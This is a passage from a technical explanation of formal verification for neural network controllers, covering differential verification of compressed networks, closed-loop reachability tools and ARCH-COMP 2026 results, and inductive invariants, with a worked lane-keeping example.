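so the difference is at most 1.05, or 0.95 with the best slopes. The x terms almost cancel, but the approximation errors of the two networks add up, even though both networks contain the same two ReLUs with the same inputs. Cutting the region at 0 would remove the errors here. A larger network can need a great many cuts.

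### Carrying the difference through the layers

Difference propagation, usually called differential verification, bounds the gap between each neuron in one network and its counterpart in the other. The checker computes these bounds layer by layer, alongside the ordinary bounds on each network.

Suppose the values h enter a layer of N with weights W and constants b, and the values h′ enter the matching layer of M with weights W′ and constants b′. Adding and subtracting Wh′ gives

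(Wh + b) − (W′h′ + b′) = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′ + (b − b′).

The term W(h − h′) passes on the gap from earlier layers. The other two terms are the gap this layer adds, which is small if compression barely changed the weights and constants.

For a ReLU, let z and z′ be the two inputs and d = z − z′ the gap between them. The gap afterwards depends on whether each ReLU is active, inactive or unstable:

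| ReLU in N | ReLU in M | Gap after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 |
| Active | Active | d |
| Active | Inactive | z |
| Inactive | Active | −z′ |
| Unstable | Inactive | ReLU(z) |
| Inactive | Unstable | −ReLU(z′) |
| Unstable | Active | d + ReLU(−z) |
| Active | Unstable | d − ReLU(−z′) |
| Unstable | Unstable | Between 0 and d |

Where a ReLU remains in the last column, the checker encloses it between two lines as usual. The bottom row holds because applying a ReLU to two values never increases the difference between them or reverses its sign. If z and z′ both lie in [−1, 1] and differ by at most 0.1, bounding each ReLU output separately only limits their difference to 1, while this rule limits it to 0.1.

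For N and M, the calculation is short:

1. Both networks receive the same x, so the gap starts at 0.
2. Their hidden layers have the same weights, so the gap at each ReLU's input is also 0.
3. All the ReLUs are unstable, so each gap afterwards lies between 0 and 0.
4. The output weights are −1 and 1 in N and −0.9 and 0.9 in M. The final gap is therefore −0.1 ReLU(x) + 0.1 ReLU(−x), and since each ReLU's output lies in [0, 1], the gap lies in [−0.1, 0.1].

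This is the true maximum. The advantage shrinks when the weights differ more. For N and the unsafe controller P, difference propagation gives 0.9, while subtracting the separate ranges gives 1.1.

### From ReluDiff to differential zonotopes

ReluDiff introduced difference propagation for neural networks in 2020. As *Revisiting Differential Verification* explains, it bounds each difference between the two networks above and below by linear functions of the input, and it requires both networks to have the same number of layers. NeuroDiff followed the same year with finer approximations and outperformed ReluDiff. The available code for VeriPrune, a later tool for pruned networks, is identical to ReluDiff's, so VeriPrune is not a separate alternative.

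MILPEquiv, also from 2020, uses mixed-integer programming instead. It encodes both networks exactly, gives them the same input and uses a solver to find the largest difference between their outputs. The solver finds the true maximum if it has enough time, but its bound before branching is again 0.95 in the lane example.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* combines difference propagation with zonotopes. A zonotope describes several quantities at once by writing each of them as

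c + g₁e₁ + … + gₙeₙ,

where c and the g's are fixed numbers, and the variables e₁ to eₙ can each take any value from −1 to 1. The quantities share these variables, so the zonotope records how they move together. Each quantity ranges from c − (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) to c + (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Weighted sums of zonotopes are exact. An unstable ReLU adds a new variable for its approximation error. In the lane controller, x = e₁ and ReLU(x) becomes 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂.

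When a checker subtracts two separately computed zonotopes, these error variables do not cancel. Comparing N with an exact copy of itself leaves four error terms of 0.25 each, so the two copies appear to differ by up to 1. VeryDiff, the tool that the paper presents, therefore computes a third zonotope for the gap, using the rules above. For the two copies, it gives 0. For N and M, the methods compare as follows:

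| Method | Bound on \|N(x) − M(x)\| |
|---|---|
| Subtracting exact ranges | 1.9 |
| Subtracting zonotopes | 1.05 |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | 0.95 |
| Zonotope for the gap | 0.15 |
| Intervals for the gap | 0.1 |

The intervals give tighter bounds here only because the network is small. The zonotope's enclosure of a ReLU includes some negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. In deeper networks, this usually matters less than the zonotope's ability to keep track of the shared variables.

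If the bound on the gap is too loose, VeryDiff halves the region along the input it estimates has the most influence and tries again. It never splits neurons, so it is not guaranteed to finish and is incomplete.

### When difference propagation helps

The paper's experiments on ε-equivalence used 306 comparisons of pruned ACAS Xu networks and 701 comparisons between a network that recognises handwritten digits and a version of it with 5% of the neurons removed. Each tool had two minutes per comparison.

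| Tool | ACAS Xu: proofs | ACAS Xu: counterexamples | Digits: proofs | Digits: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on the ACAS Xu problems that both tools solved. The comparison somewhat favors VeryDiff, because α,β-CROWN ran on a single processor thread without the GPU it is designed for. VeryDiff also proved the weaker, one-output condition that NeuroDiff checks in more cases than NeuroDiff did, 169 to 121 on ACAS Xu and 457 to 410 on digits.

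The more informative test compared VeryDiff with and without difference propagation, leaving everything else unchanged. Without it, the number of proofs fell from 352 to 23 on digits, but only from 150 to 149 on ACAS Xu, where the typical problem took less time. VeryDiff's lead over α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu must therefore have some other cause. Splitting the input region is enough for most proofs with the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but not with the 784 inputs of digits. An engineer comparing two small controllers with a handful of inputs may gain little from a specialised tool.

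Difference propagation also helps more when the two networks are similar. On small networks that classify rice grains, the median speed-up was more than 100-fold when the weights differed by less than 20 in total, and it declined as the difference grew. Speed-ups were also smaller with four hidden layers than with two, partly because approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer.

For top-1 equivalence, difference propagation made the results slightly worse. On one set of digit networks, VeryDiff proved 1,401 conditions with it and 1,433 without it. To see why, suppose the checker has shown that M's lead for the best option differs from N's by at most 0.3. Top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where N's lead is almost 0. For those inputs, M's lead could be about −0.3, which would mean that M ranks another option higher. The bound therefore can't prove equivalence, and computing it only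 adds time.

If the condition covers only inputs where N is at least 90% confident, N's lead is at least 2.2 and M's must be at least 1.9, so the bound on the gap is enough for a proof. For one particle-physics network, VeryDiff proved agreement at 90% confidence in five minutes. Without difference propagation, it had covered 19% of the region after ten minutes, despite making four times as many cuts. Across all the particle-physics networks and confidence thresholds, VeryDiff proved 77 conditions, compared with 73 without difference propagation and 18 for α,β-CROWN.

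### Two runs of one network

Global robustness compares two runs of the same network on slightly different inputs. Both runs use the same weights, so W − W′ = 0 and the only source of a gap is the difference between the inputs. If two lane positions differ by at most 0.05, the gap after each of N's ReLUs is at most 0.05, which gives a bound of 0.1 on the difference between the commands. The true maximum is 0.05, while subtracting the two commands' separate ranges would give a bound of 2.

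Athavale and colleagues adapted VeryDiff to this problem in a tool called TwoSafe. The difficulty lies in describing the pairs of inputs. If both runs share all their variables, the inputs are always equal and the checker misses real violations. If they share none, it loses the information that the inputs are close. TwoSafe gives them one shared variable and one private variable each. For the lane vehicle, with the same distance of 0.05, this gives

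x = 0.975e₁ + 0.025e₂ and x′ = 0.975e₁ + 0.025e₃.

Both positions range over [−1, 1] and differ by at most 0.05. Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that this construction covers exactly the intended pairs.

TwoSafe splits the range of e₁, which gives two parts that cover positions from −1 to 0.025 and from −0.025 to 1. These overlap enough to include pairs with one position on each side of 0, such as −0.01 and 0.02. If the checker instead cut the region at 0 and examined each half separately, it would miss all such pairs.

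An earlier checker for confidence-based robustness had handled networks with at most 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe verified a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings. It proved within seconds that, anywhere in the normalised input range, changing every reading by up to 0.001 never changes a decision made with more than 60% confidence. The earlier checker ran out of memory on this network. The network's designers had trained it with a technique that tends to make verification easier, so other networks of this size may be harder to verify.

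On an ACAS Xu network, the same proof took 6,914 seconds and 168,798 splits, but at a 99% confidence threshold it took 146 seconds. These proofs are weaker than "global robustness" suggests, because they cover only the region of φ1, where the ownship is fast and the intruder is distant and almost stationary. Athavale and colleagues also found no input in that region that reaches the required confidence. If none exists, the condition holds trivially.

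### Splitting on the sign of a difference

SABRE, the tool by Fukuda and colleagues, uses branch and bound for global robustness without confidence thresholds. It splits cases by which of the two runs has the larger input at a given ReLU, whereas ordinary neuron splitting uses the sign of the ReLU's input. Let z and z′ be the inputs in the two runs, and let d = z − z′. If z ≥ z′, the gap after the ReLU lies between 0 and d, and if z ≤ z′, it lies between d and 0. Without the split, the tool must enclose both cases between two straight lines, which also admits impossible gaps. SABRE passes the resulting constraints to a linear-programming solver and chooses the next neuron to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bound.

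Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. It first runs RaVeN, an existing tool that bounds the gaps without splitting, and then works on the problems that RaVeN leaves open. For comparison, they ran two versions that split individual neurons in the ordinary way. The table gives the better of these two for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by ordinary splitting |
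|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR (everyday objects) | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 problems, or 39%. The choice of which neuron to split mattered a great deal. When SABRE chose neurons at random, splitting solved only 44 more problems on ACAS Xu and 9 more on GTSRB. The image problems are less global than the name suggests, because both inputs must lie close to one particular image.

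On CIFAR, ordinary splitting did better overall, but the result depended on the permitted distance between the inputs. Ordinary splitting solved 16 additional problems at the smallest distance and 4 at the largest, while SABRE solved 5 and 8. When the inputs are very close, the gaps are already narrow, so knowing their sign tightens the bounds only slightly. The CIFAR network also has many more unstable ReLUs than the others, and splitting on the sign of a gap does not make them stable.

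That is also why SABRE is incomplete. In two runs of N with x at most 0.05 above x′, the sign of every gap is known. The first ReLU's gap lies between 0 and 0.05, and the second's between −0.05 and 0. These constraints allow both gaps to reach their full size at once, which would make the commands differ by 0.1. In fact, whenever one gap reaches its full size, the other is 0. SABRE has no signs left to split on, so it cannot prove a limit of 0.06, although the true maximum is 0.05. Ordinary splitting would settle this case, because fixing which ReLUs are active makes both runs linear. Fukuda and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of split, but SABRE does not yet do so.

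### Testing a reported counterexample

A checker that uses approximations can report an input that violates the condition only in the approximation. In the lane example, the linear bounds with the best slopes allow N and M to differ by 0.95 at x = 0, where both networks in fact output 0. An engineer can test a reported counterexample in three steps:

1. Check that the input lies in the region. For two runs, check both inputs and the distance between them.
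2. Run both networks on it and compare their actual outputs with the limit.
3. If the condition mentions confidence, calculate it with the softmax formula and not with the checker's approximation.

False counterexamples are common enough to make this worthwhile. Marabou returned 13 false counterexamples in the ε-equivalence experiments. The earlier checker that Athavale and colleagues used for comparison reported violations on two networks at confidence thresholds where TwoSafe proved robustness. Manual inspection showed that all of these violations were false. That checker's approximation of the confidence can be wrong by as much as 0.40 with five options.

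If the counterexample is false, the condition may still fail somewhere else. In the particle-physics experiments, VeryDiff's first counterexample was false in 62 cases. In 52 of them, VeryDiff found a real one when it continued the search.

A general checker may be better for the initial search for counterexamples. On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN found 110 and VeryDiff found 62, probably because α,β-CROWN starts with a dedicated attack. An engineer can therefore run α,β-CROWN on the merged network first, then use a specialised tool for the proof.

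### Networks without matching neurons

Difference propagation needs every neuron to have a counterpart in the other network. If pruning has removed some neurons, the tool can fill each empty place with a dummy neuron that always outputs 0, so the difference there is the original neuron's output. Both VeryDiff and SimCert pad networks this way.

Padding works only if the remaining neurons are in the same order in both networks. Suppose someone swaps N's two hidden neurons along with their weights. The function stays the same, but the checker now compares ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x), and interval difference propagation gives a bound of 4, which is looser than the bound of 2 from subtracting the separate ranges. The engineer can rearrange the neurons within a layer to match before running the tool, since their order does not affect the output.

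If a student network has different layers or was trained from scratch, its neurons usually have no meaningful counterparts in the other network. The engineer can then merge the two networks and use a general checker. Comparing each network with the same simple function may also help. For example, if two lane controllers each stay within 0.05 of −x, they stay within 0.1 of each other, and proving each 0.05 bound involves only one network.

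### A guarantee for most inputs

When a full proof fails, a probabilistic certificate may still be possible. SimCert, by Li and colleagues, gives a lower bound on the share of inputs for which two networks differ by at most ε. It uses difference propagation to find two linear functions of the input that bound the difference between the networks' outputs from below and above. It then computes the mean and variance of these functions and applies Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the probability that a quantity is far from its mean. Earlier methods used Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance and usually gives a weaker result when the variance is small.

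The certified share of inputs can be far below the true share. In an example by Li and colleagues, x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the gap lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality certifies 13.9% of inputs and Bernstein's certifies 23.6%. But the upper bound never exceeds 0.43 and the lower bound is above −0.5 when x is above about −0.56, so the two bounds alone guarantee that the gap is within the tolerance for 78% of inputs. An engineer can calculate this share directly when there is only one input variable, and the inequalities become useful when there are many.

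The certificate does not identify the remaining inputs or limit how much the networks differ on them. It also assumes that the inputs vary independently, which is rarely true in a control system. In cruise control, for example, the gap to the car ahead depends on earlier relative speeds. Even if M is close to N for 99% of inputs, most of the fifty evaluations in a braking manoeuvre may fall in the other 1%.

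Random testing gives a similar guarantee for any distribution the engineer can sample independently. If the two networks agree within the tolerance on all 3,000 samples, the engineer can be 95% confident that they agree on at least 99.9% of inputs from that distribution.

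## Checking the closed loop over a fixed time

To prove that the lane vehicle stays safe for five steps, a checker must bound its position at every step from every starting position with |x₀| ≤ 1. The reachable set Xₜ is the set of states the loop can be in at step t. With the controller N, each step shrinks this set to a fifth of its width, so X₅ extends 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 metres to each side of the centre. Tools can rarely compute Xₜ exactly for nonlinear plants, so they compute an over-approximation X̂ₜ that contains it.

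### Reach and avoid conditions

Most closed-loop requirements with a fixed horizon T combine two conditions. For a goal set G and an unsafe set Aₜ that may change with time, *Closing the Loop* defines them as

reach: for all x₀ ∈ X₀ there is a t from 0 to T such that xₜ ∈ G,

avoid: for all t from 0 to T: Xₜ ∩ Aₜ = ∅.

If disturbances act on the plant, one initial state can lead to several states at step t, and all of them must lie in G. An unsafe set that changes over time can also express a deadline. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a pendulum's angle must be between 0 and 1 radian from half a second onwards, so all other angles become unsafe then.

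A tool proves the avoid condition by showing that no X̂ₜ intersects Aₜ. To prove the reach condition, it usually looks for one step at which X̂ₜ lies entirely inside G. This test is stricter than the condition, because it requires all trajectories to be in the goal at the same step. If some trajectories pass through the goal at step 8 and the others at step 10, the condition holds but the test fails. Dividing the starting set solves this problem, since the tool can then use a different step for each part.

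### One control interval at a time

The standard procedure repeats the following steps until the horizon:

1. Take a set that contains all current states, beginning with the starting set.
2. Bound the network's output over this set, using the methods for a single network.
3. Integrate the plant's equations over one control interval, with the output held constant at any value within those bounds. The result must enclose the states during the interval as well as at its end.
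4. Compare this enclosure with the unsafe set and the goal.
5. Use the set at the end of the interval as the new current set.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, hold the output constant by adding the command u to the plant's state with the equation u̇ = 0, so the integration method needs no special case for it. They also divide each control interval into much shorter steps, because the enclosures are tight only over short times.

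For a plant in discrete time, such as the lane vehicle, step 3 is a single evaluation of a formula.

### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

The simplest way to store a set of states is as a box. A Taylor model keeps more information. It describes the state as a polynomial in the starting state and the time, plus an interval that covers the remaining error:

x(τ) ∈ p(x₀, τ) + I.

Tools find p and I by Picard iteration, which repeatedly substitutes a guess into the plant's equation and integrates. Suppose the lane vehicle drifts continuously according to ẋ = 2x, with |x₀| ≤ 1 and a step of 0.1 seconds:

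1. Begin with the guess x(τ) = x₀. Integrating 2x₀ and adding the starting state gives x₀(1 + 2τ).
2. Repeating this with the new guess gives p = x₀(1 + 2τ + 2τ²).
3. Add a trial error interval [−r, r] to p and integrate again. The result differs from p by at most (4/3)τ³ + 2τr, which is 0.00133 + 0.2r at the end of the step.
4. If this error is no larger than r, the trial interval is valid. r = 0.001 fails, because the new error is 0.00153. r = 0.002 succeeds, with a new error of 0.00173.

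The position after 0.1 seconds is therefore within 0.00173 of 1.22x₀. The exact value is about 1.2214x₀.

The number of terms in the polynomial rises steeply with its degree and the number of state variables, so Shen and Chou keep only linear terms and their products with time.

A polynomial zonotope extends the zonotope from the previous section by also allowing powers and products of the variables e₁, e₂ and so on, such as e₁² or e₁e₂, so it can represent curved sets. If a speed v lies between −1 and 1 and the plant's equations contain v², the pair (e₁, e₁²) describes v and v² exactly. An ordinary zonotope has to enclose this curve in a flat-sided region, which includes impossible combinations such as v = 0 with v² = 1.

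Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with linear bound propagation, while JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes.

Two older tools took other approaches. Verisig, from 2018, used the fact that the sigmoid function satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ) to rewrite the whole network as differential equations, which it passed to a Taylor-model tool together with the plant. NNV represents sets as stars, which are weighted sums of fixed vectors whose weights satisfy linear constraints. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) explains that NNV relies on CORA for nonlinear plants. NNV took part in the competition in 2025 but not in 2026.

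### Why the bounds blow up

Suppose the lane vehicle is within w metres of the centre. Interval arithmetic shows that N's command lies between −w and w. If the tool treats position and command as independent, it must allow for a vehicle at w that steers outwards by w. The bound on the next position is then 1.2w + w = 2.2w.

Linear bounds express the command in terms of x. They place N(x) within 0.5w of −x, so the next position is within 0.5w of 0.2x, and the bound is 0.7w. Starting from w = 1, five steps give very different results:

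| Method | Factor per step | Bound after five steps (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Position and command treated as independent | 2.2 | 51.5 |
| Linear bounds in terms of the position | 0.7 | 0.168 |
| Exact calculation | 0.2 | 0.00032 |

The independent treatment fails immediately because its bound of 2.2 exceeds the safety limit of 1.5. Linear bounds prove the avoid condition for any horizon, since the bound shrinks at every step, but they are too loose to prove some reach conditions. For example, the vehicle comes within a centimetre of the centre in three steps, but linear bounds can only prove that it does so within thirteen.

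A less effective controller leaves less room for such errors. With P, the true factor is 1.1 and linear bounds give 1.15. The vehicle stays within 1.5 metres for four steps, but the computed bound reaches 1.52 metres at the third step, so the proof fails.

Further errors arise when the plant has several state variables. For example, a plant might rotate a square of states by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If the tool replaces the set with this box every time, the width grows 16-fold in eight steps, although the real square is back where it began. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect.

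Frequent control increases the accumulated error, since every evaluation of the network adds some. In the ARCH-COMP benchmark of balancing a pole on a cart, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which takes 500 evaluations. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency is why most tools fail on the benchmark.

### Splitting the starting set

A tool can divide the starting set into pieces and follow each one separately. If it treats position and command as independent, the width of each piece still grows by a factor of 2.2 per step, so the pieces must start small. For the lane vehicle, a five-step proof needs 35 equal pieces and a ten-step proof needs 1,771. With four state variables, 35 divisions along each would make 1.5 million pieces.

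Splitting works much better when combined with linear bounds. A single cut at 0 makes all the ReLUs in N and P stable, so the bounds become exact. The four-step proof for P then succeeds with two pieces.

GPUs can process many pieces at once. In one test by Shen and Chou, using eight pieces reduced the volume of the computed set by 70%, while running time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The benefit was smaller for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. Without splitting, the computed horizontal range of the arm's tip was 0.84 wide, and using 512 pieces reduced it only to 0.74. Random simulations covered a range of 0.48, so the true width is at least 0.48.

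### Keeping the dependence between steps

The linear bounds in the lane example preserve the connection between position and command within one step. Li and colleagues do this by giving α,β-CROWN the whole one-step map f(x, N(x)) as a single graph, instead of bounding the network first and the plant afterwards. A tool can also chain several copies of this graph and bound a later state directly in terms of the starting state. Engineers call this symbolic reachability, as opposed to concrete reachability, which computes a new box after every step.

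For the rotating square, the symbolic version combines eight turns of 45 degrees into one full turn and recovers the original square. For the lane vehicle, chaining the same linear bounds does not improve the result, because an interval loses nothing between steps when there is only one state variable.

The chained graph grows with the horizon, so the bounds take longer to compute. Shen and Chou compared joint propagation with their own step-by-step tool, DiffReach, on a randomly initialised network that predicts a plant's next state. Over ten steps, joint propagation gave slightly tighter sets, but DiffReach was about 100 times as fast.

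DiffReach also keeps some dependence between steps. Many earlier tools convert a Taylor model to a box before passing it to the network, which discards the relations between the state variables. DiffReach passes the linear terms to the network too. It requires the network's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so that the output is again a Taylor model. On a quadrotor modeled in continuous time, DiffReach computed much tighter sets than immrax with a similar running time. Up to 95% of immrax's sets became infinitely large.

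Long horizons remain difficult even for DiffReach. In another quadrotor test, the computed sets typically had 1.9 times the volume covered by simulations. Over a horizon five times as long, the ratio was 18.6, excluding runs whose sets became infinite. Splitting the orientation variables into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of unstable runs from 42% to 24%.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

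Two networks can give the same commands and still differ in how hard they are to verify. The network

N′(x) = 10 − ReLU(x + 10)

gives −x for every x above −10, just as N does. Its only ReLU is active throughout the starting set, so linear bounds are exact and the factor per step is 0.2 instead of 0.7.

Training can favour networks with tight bounds. Shen and Chou add a penalty to the usual training objective:

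total loss = task loss + λ · log(1 + total width of the computed reachable sets).

The constant λ weights the penalty. Large reachable sets can make early training unstable, so training begins with one-step predictions and gradually lengthens the horizon. The resulting networks had much tighter reachable sets and performed only slightly worse at their tasks.

The navigation benchmark in ARCH-COMP tests the same idea. A robot must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The tools found the controller trained on sets of states much easier than its equally large counterpart from ordinary reinforcement learning:

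| Tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result reported | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA could verify the standard controller only by repeatedly splitting the starting set.

This remedy requires access to the training process, and the retrained controller is a new network that needs its own proofs. Robust training also doesn't guarantee that a controller meets its specification. In the double-pendulum benchmark, the "more robust" controller violates its condition while the "less robust" one satisfies a looser condition.

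### What the tools achieved in ARCH-COMP 2026

The competition's four tools ran on the same hardware. The 12 benchmarks comprise 23 instances, some of which the correct answer refutes. CORA and CROWN-Reach each settled 21, although CORA settled one of these only for a smaller starting set. JuliaReach settled 15 and immrax 6, in immrax's case without the sample-and-hold. The following table gives the times in seconds for some of the harder proofs and two easier ones:

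| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle (simple car) | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | No result reported | Unknown |

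The quadrotor must bring its altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and keep it there. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces for this proof. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers narrowed each variable's starting range to a hundredth of its width. CORA had no such advantage on the double pendulum, which the other two tools verified. An engineer whose tool returns "unknown" therefore has good reason to try another.

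When a condition is false, a simulation usually finds a violation within seconds. Simulations have rounding errors, so CORA and JuliaReach then compute a reachable set around the violating run to confirm that the violation is real.

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaching another must stay below a speed limit that decreases as the two get closer. The limit in metres per second is

0.2 + 0.002054 × distance in metres.

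Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear condition. But CORA's reachable set also grew out of control, and JuliaReach found a proof when its developers halved the range of starting speeds. A narrow initial margin may also have contributed to the failures. At the closest starting position, about 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting speed is 0.396. This leaves a margin of less than 2%, which even a small over-approximation can exceed. Halving the range of starting speeds raises the margin to about 50%.

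All the controllers in the competition are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. VNN-COMP, by comparison, includes a network with 138 million parameters. Progress since 2025 has mainly been in speed. The four tools settled essentially the same instances as the year before, but JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Branch and bound on the whole loop

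CLIPPER, the tool that *Closing the Loop* introduces, applies branch and bound to a graph of the entire closed loop over all its time steps. To include a nonlinear plant, it needs linear bounds on the plant's equations as well as on the network. It obtains a lower bound on a function f as follows:

1. Choose a grid of points and a lower value L(p) at each point p, such that the flat pieces connecting these values lie below f.
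2. Choose any slope a.
3. Set the offset b to the smallest value of L(p) − a·p on the grid.

The function a·x + b then lies below every grid value, and therefore below the flat pieces and f. An upper bound uses the largest value instead. Every slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can optimise the slopes as α,β-CROWN optimises α.

CLIPPER begins with concrete reachability and uses the symbolic version where the check fails. If the bounds are still too loose, it can split a neuron or a state variable. It can split the state at intermediate steps as well as at the start, which lets it refine the bounds at the point in the manoeuvre where they are loosest. On two benchmarks, allowing intermediate splits made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than using the same number of splits at the start, but the computation took 15 to 25% longer.

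Across the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, CLIPPER's selection rule never led it to split a neuron. For the unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 ReLUs were unstable in the initial pass. Most of the error came from the plant, so a better network checker alone would not have helped much.

The paper compares CLIPPER with other tools on 12 instances, converted to discrete time. It counts 10 as solved by CLIPPER and eight by CORA. The lead in actual proofs is smaller, because four of the 12 conditions are false in discrete time and the paper counts those as solved if a tool merely computes the reachable sets. Of the eight true conditions, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five:

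| True condition | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation, controller trained on sets | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | No proof | No proof |

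CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation controllers. According to the paper, the wrapping effect is probably the reason, since CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes and these vehicles turn.

Boxes may also contribute to CLIPPER's two failures, which the paper does not trace to a specific cause. A box can fit a rotating quadrotor's states loosely, and a box around the docking spacecraft's states combines the closest position with the highest speed even if no trajectory reaches both at once. But boxes can't be the whole explanation, because CORA uses more flexible sets and failed on the same two instances. CORA did verify the quadrotor in continuous time, so the conversion to discrete time may matter too.

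CLIPPER's developers also tried it on an emergency braking system that uses camera images, with a second network generating the images. An earlier analysis had left 3,868 of 10,000 regions of the state space undecided. The developers settled 1,116 of these. A simple calculation of the car's minimum deceleration was enough for 1,105 of them, and analyzing the network settled only the other 11.

### Working backwards from the goal or the unsafe set

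A forward analysis accumulates errors over the whole horizon. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the forward analysis by also working backwards from the end, as Bak and Tran did from collisions in their ACAS Xu analysis. To prove that P keeps the lane vehicle safe for four steps, one can compute two steps in each direction. After two steps, the vehicle is at most 1.21 metres from the centre. It can reach the unsafe set two steps later only from positions at least 1.5/1.1² ≈ 1.24 metres from the centre. These two ranges do not overlap, and the vehicle is also safe after one and three steps, so it is safe for all four.

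Disturbances make the backward step more complicated, because one state can have several successors:

- For an avoid condition, FABRIC needs every state that may lead to the unsafe set. It computes an over-approximation of these states, and the forward set must not touch it.
- For a reach condition, FABRIC needs states that must lead to the goal under every disturbance. Here it computes an under-approximation, which contains only such states, and the forward set must lie entirely inside it.

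The under-approximation is harder to find. In most cases, FABRIC's best method samples states, keeps those that certainly reach the target, and fits a large box between them. It then runs a forward analysis on the whole box, because the states between successful samples may not reach the target.

Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with the forward method on which it builds, using controllers of three sizes for each plant. The table shows the times in seconds for the largest controllers:

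| Plant | Forward only, both conditions | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

A single forward run checks both conditions, but FABRIC needs a separate run for each. If a unicycle controller has to satisfy both, FABRIC is about 3.7 times as fast as the forward run, not seven times. For attitude control, it takes twice as long as the forward run. The speedup on the unicycle came from replacing only the last 3 of 50 forward steps.

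FABRIC speeds up a slow forward method, so other tools may still be faster. It took 521 seconds to prove both conditions for the medium unicycle controller. CLIPPER, running on a GPU, took 79 seconds to verify the competition's controller, which has the same number of neurons but different weights.

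## Proving safety for unlimited time

A reachability proof for T steps does not guarantee safety at step T + 1. With the unsafe controller P, for example, the lane vehicle is safe for four steps but not for five. With the original controller N, calculating one step is enough to prove safety for all later steps. Every position within 1 metre of the centre leads to one within 0.2 metres, so every later step starts from a position that the first calculation already covered.

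A certificate generalises this argument. It is a set of states, or a function of the state, that satisfies conditions on the starting states, the unsafe states and the loop's motion at each state. Once a checker has proved these conditions, it follows that the loop stays safe at all later times. Below, we write the closed loop as x⁺ = g(x) in discrete time and ẋ = g(x) in continuous time. For the lane vehicle with N, g(x) = 0.2x.

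### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set S that satisfies three conditions:

- S contains every starting state: X₀ ⊆ S.
- S contains no unsafe state: S ∩ U = ∅.
- One step never leaves S: for all x ∈ S, g(x) ∈ S.

The proof is by induction. The first state is in S, and whenever one state is in S, so is the next. The loop therefore stays in S forever and never reaches an unsafe state. The interval [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant for N. No such set exists for P, because the vehicle reaches unsafe states.

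In continuous time, the third condition is that the velocity g(x) must not point outwards anywhere on the boundary of S. A trajectory cannot jump, so it can leave S only by crossing the boundary. Nagumo's theorem makes this argument precise, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses it to prove invariance under disturbances.

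The set of all safe states is usually not an invariant. If the vehicle's state included its sideways speed, a vehicle just inside the lane edge and moving outwards would be safe now but not a moment later. The engineer has to find a smaller set that excludes such states.

### Barrier certificates

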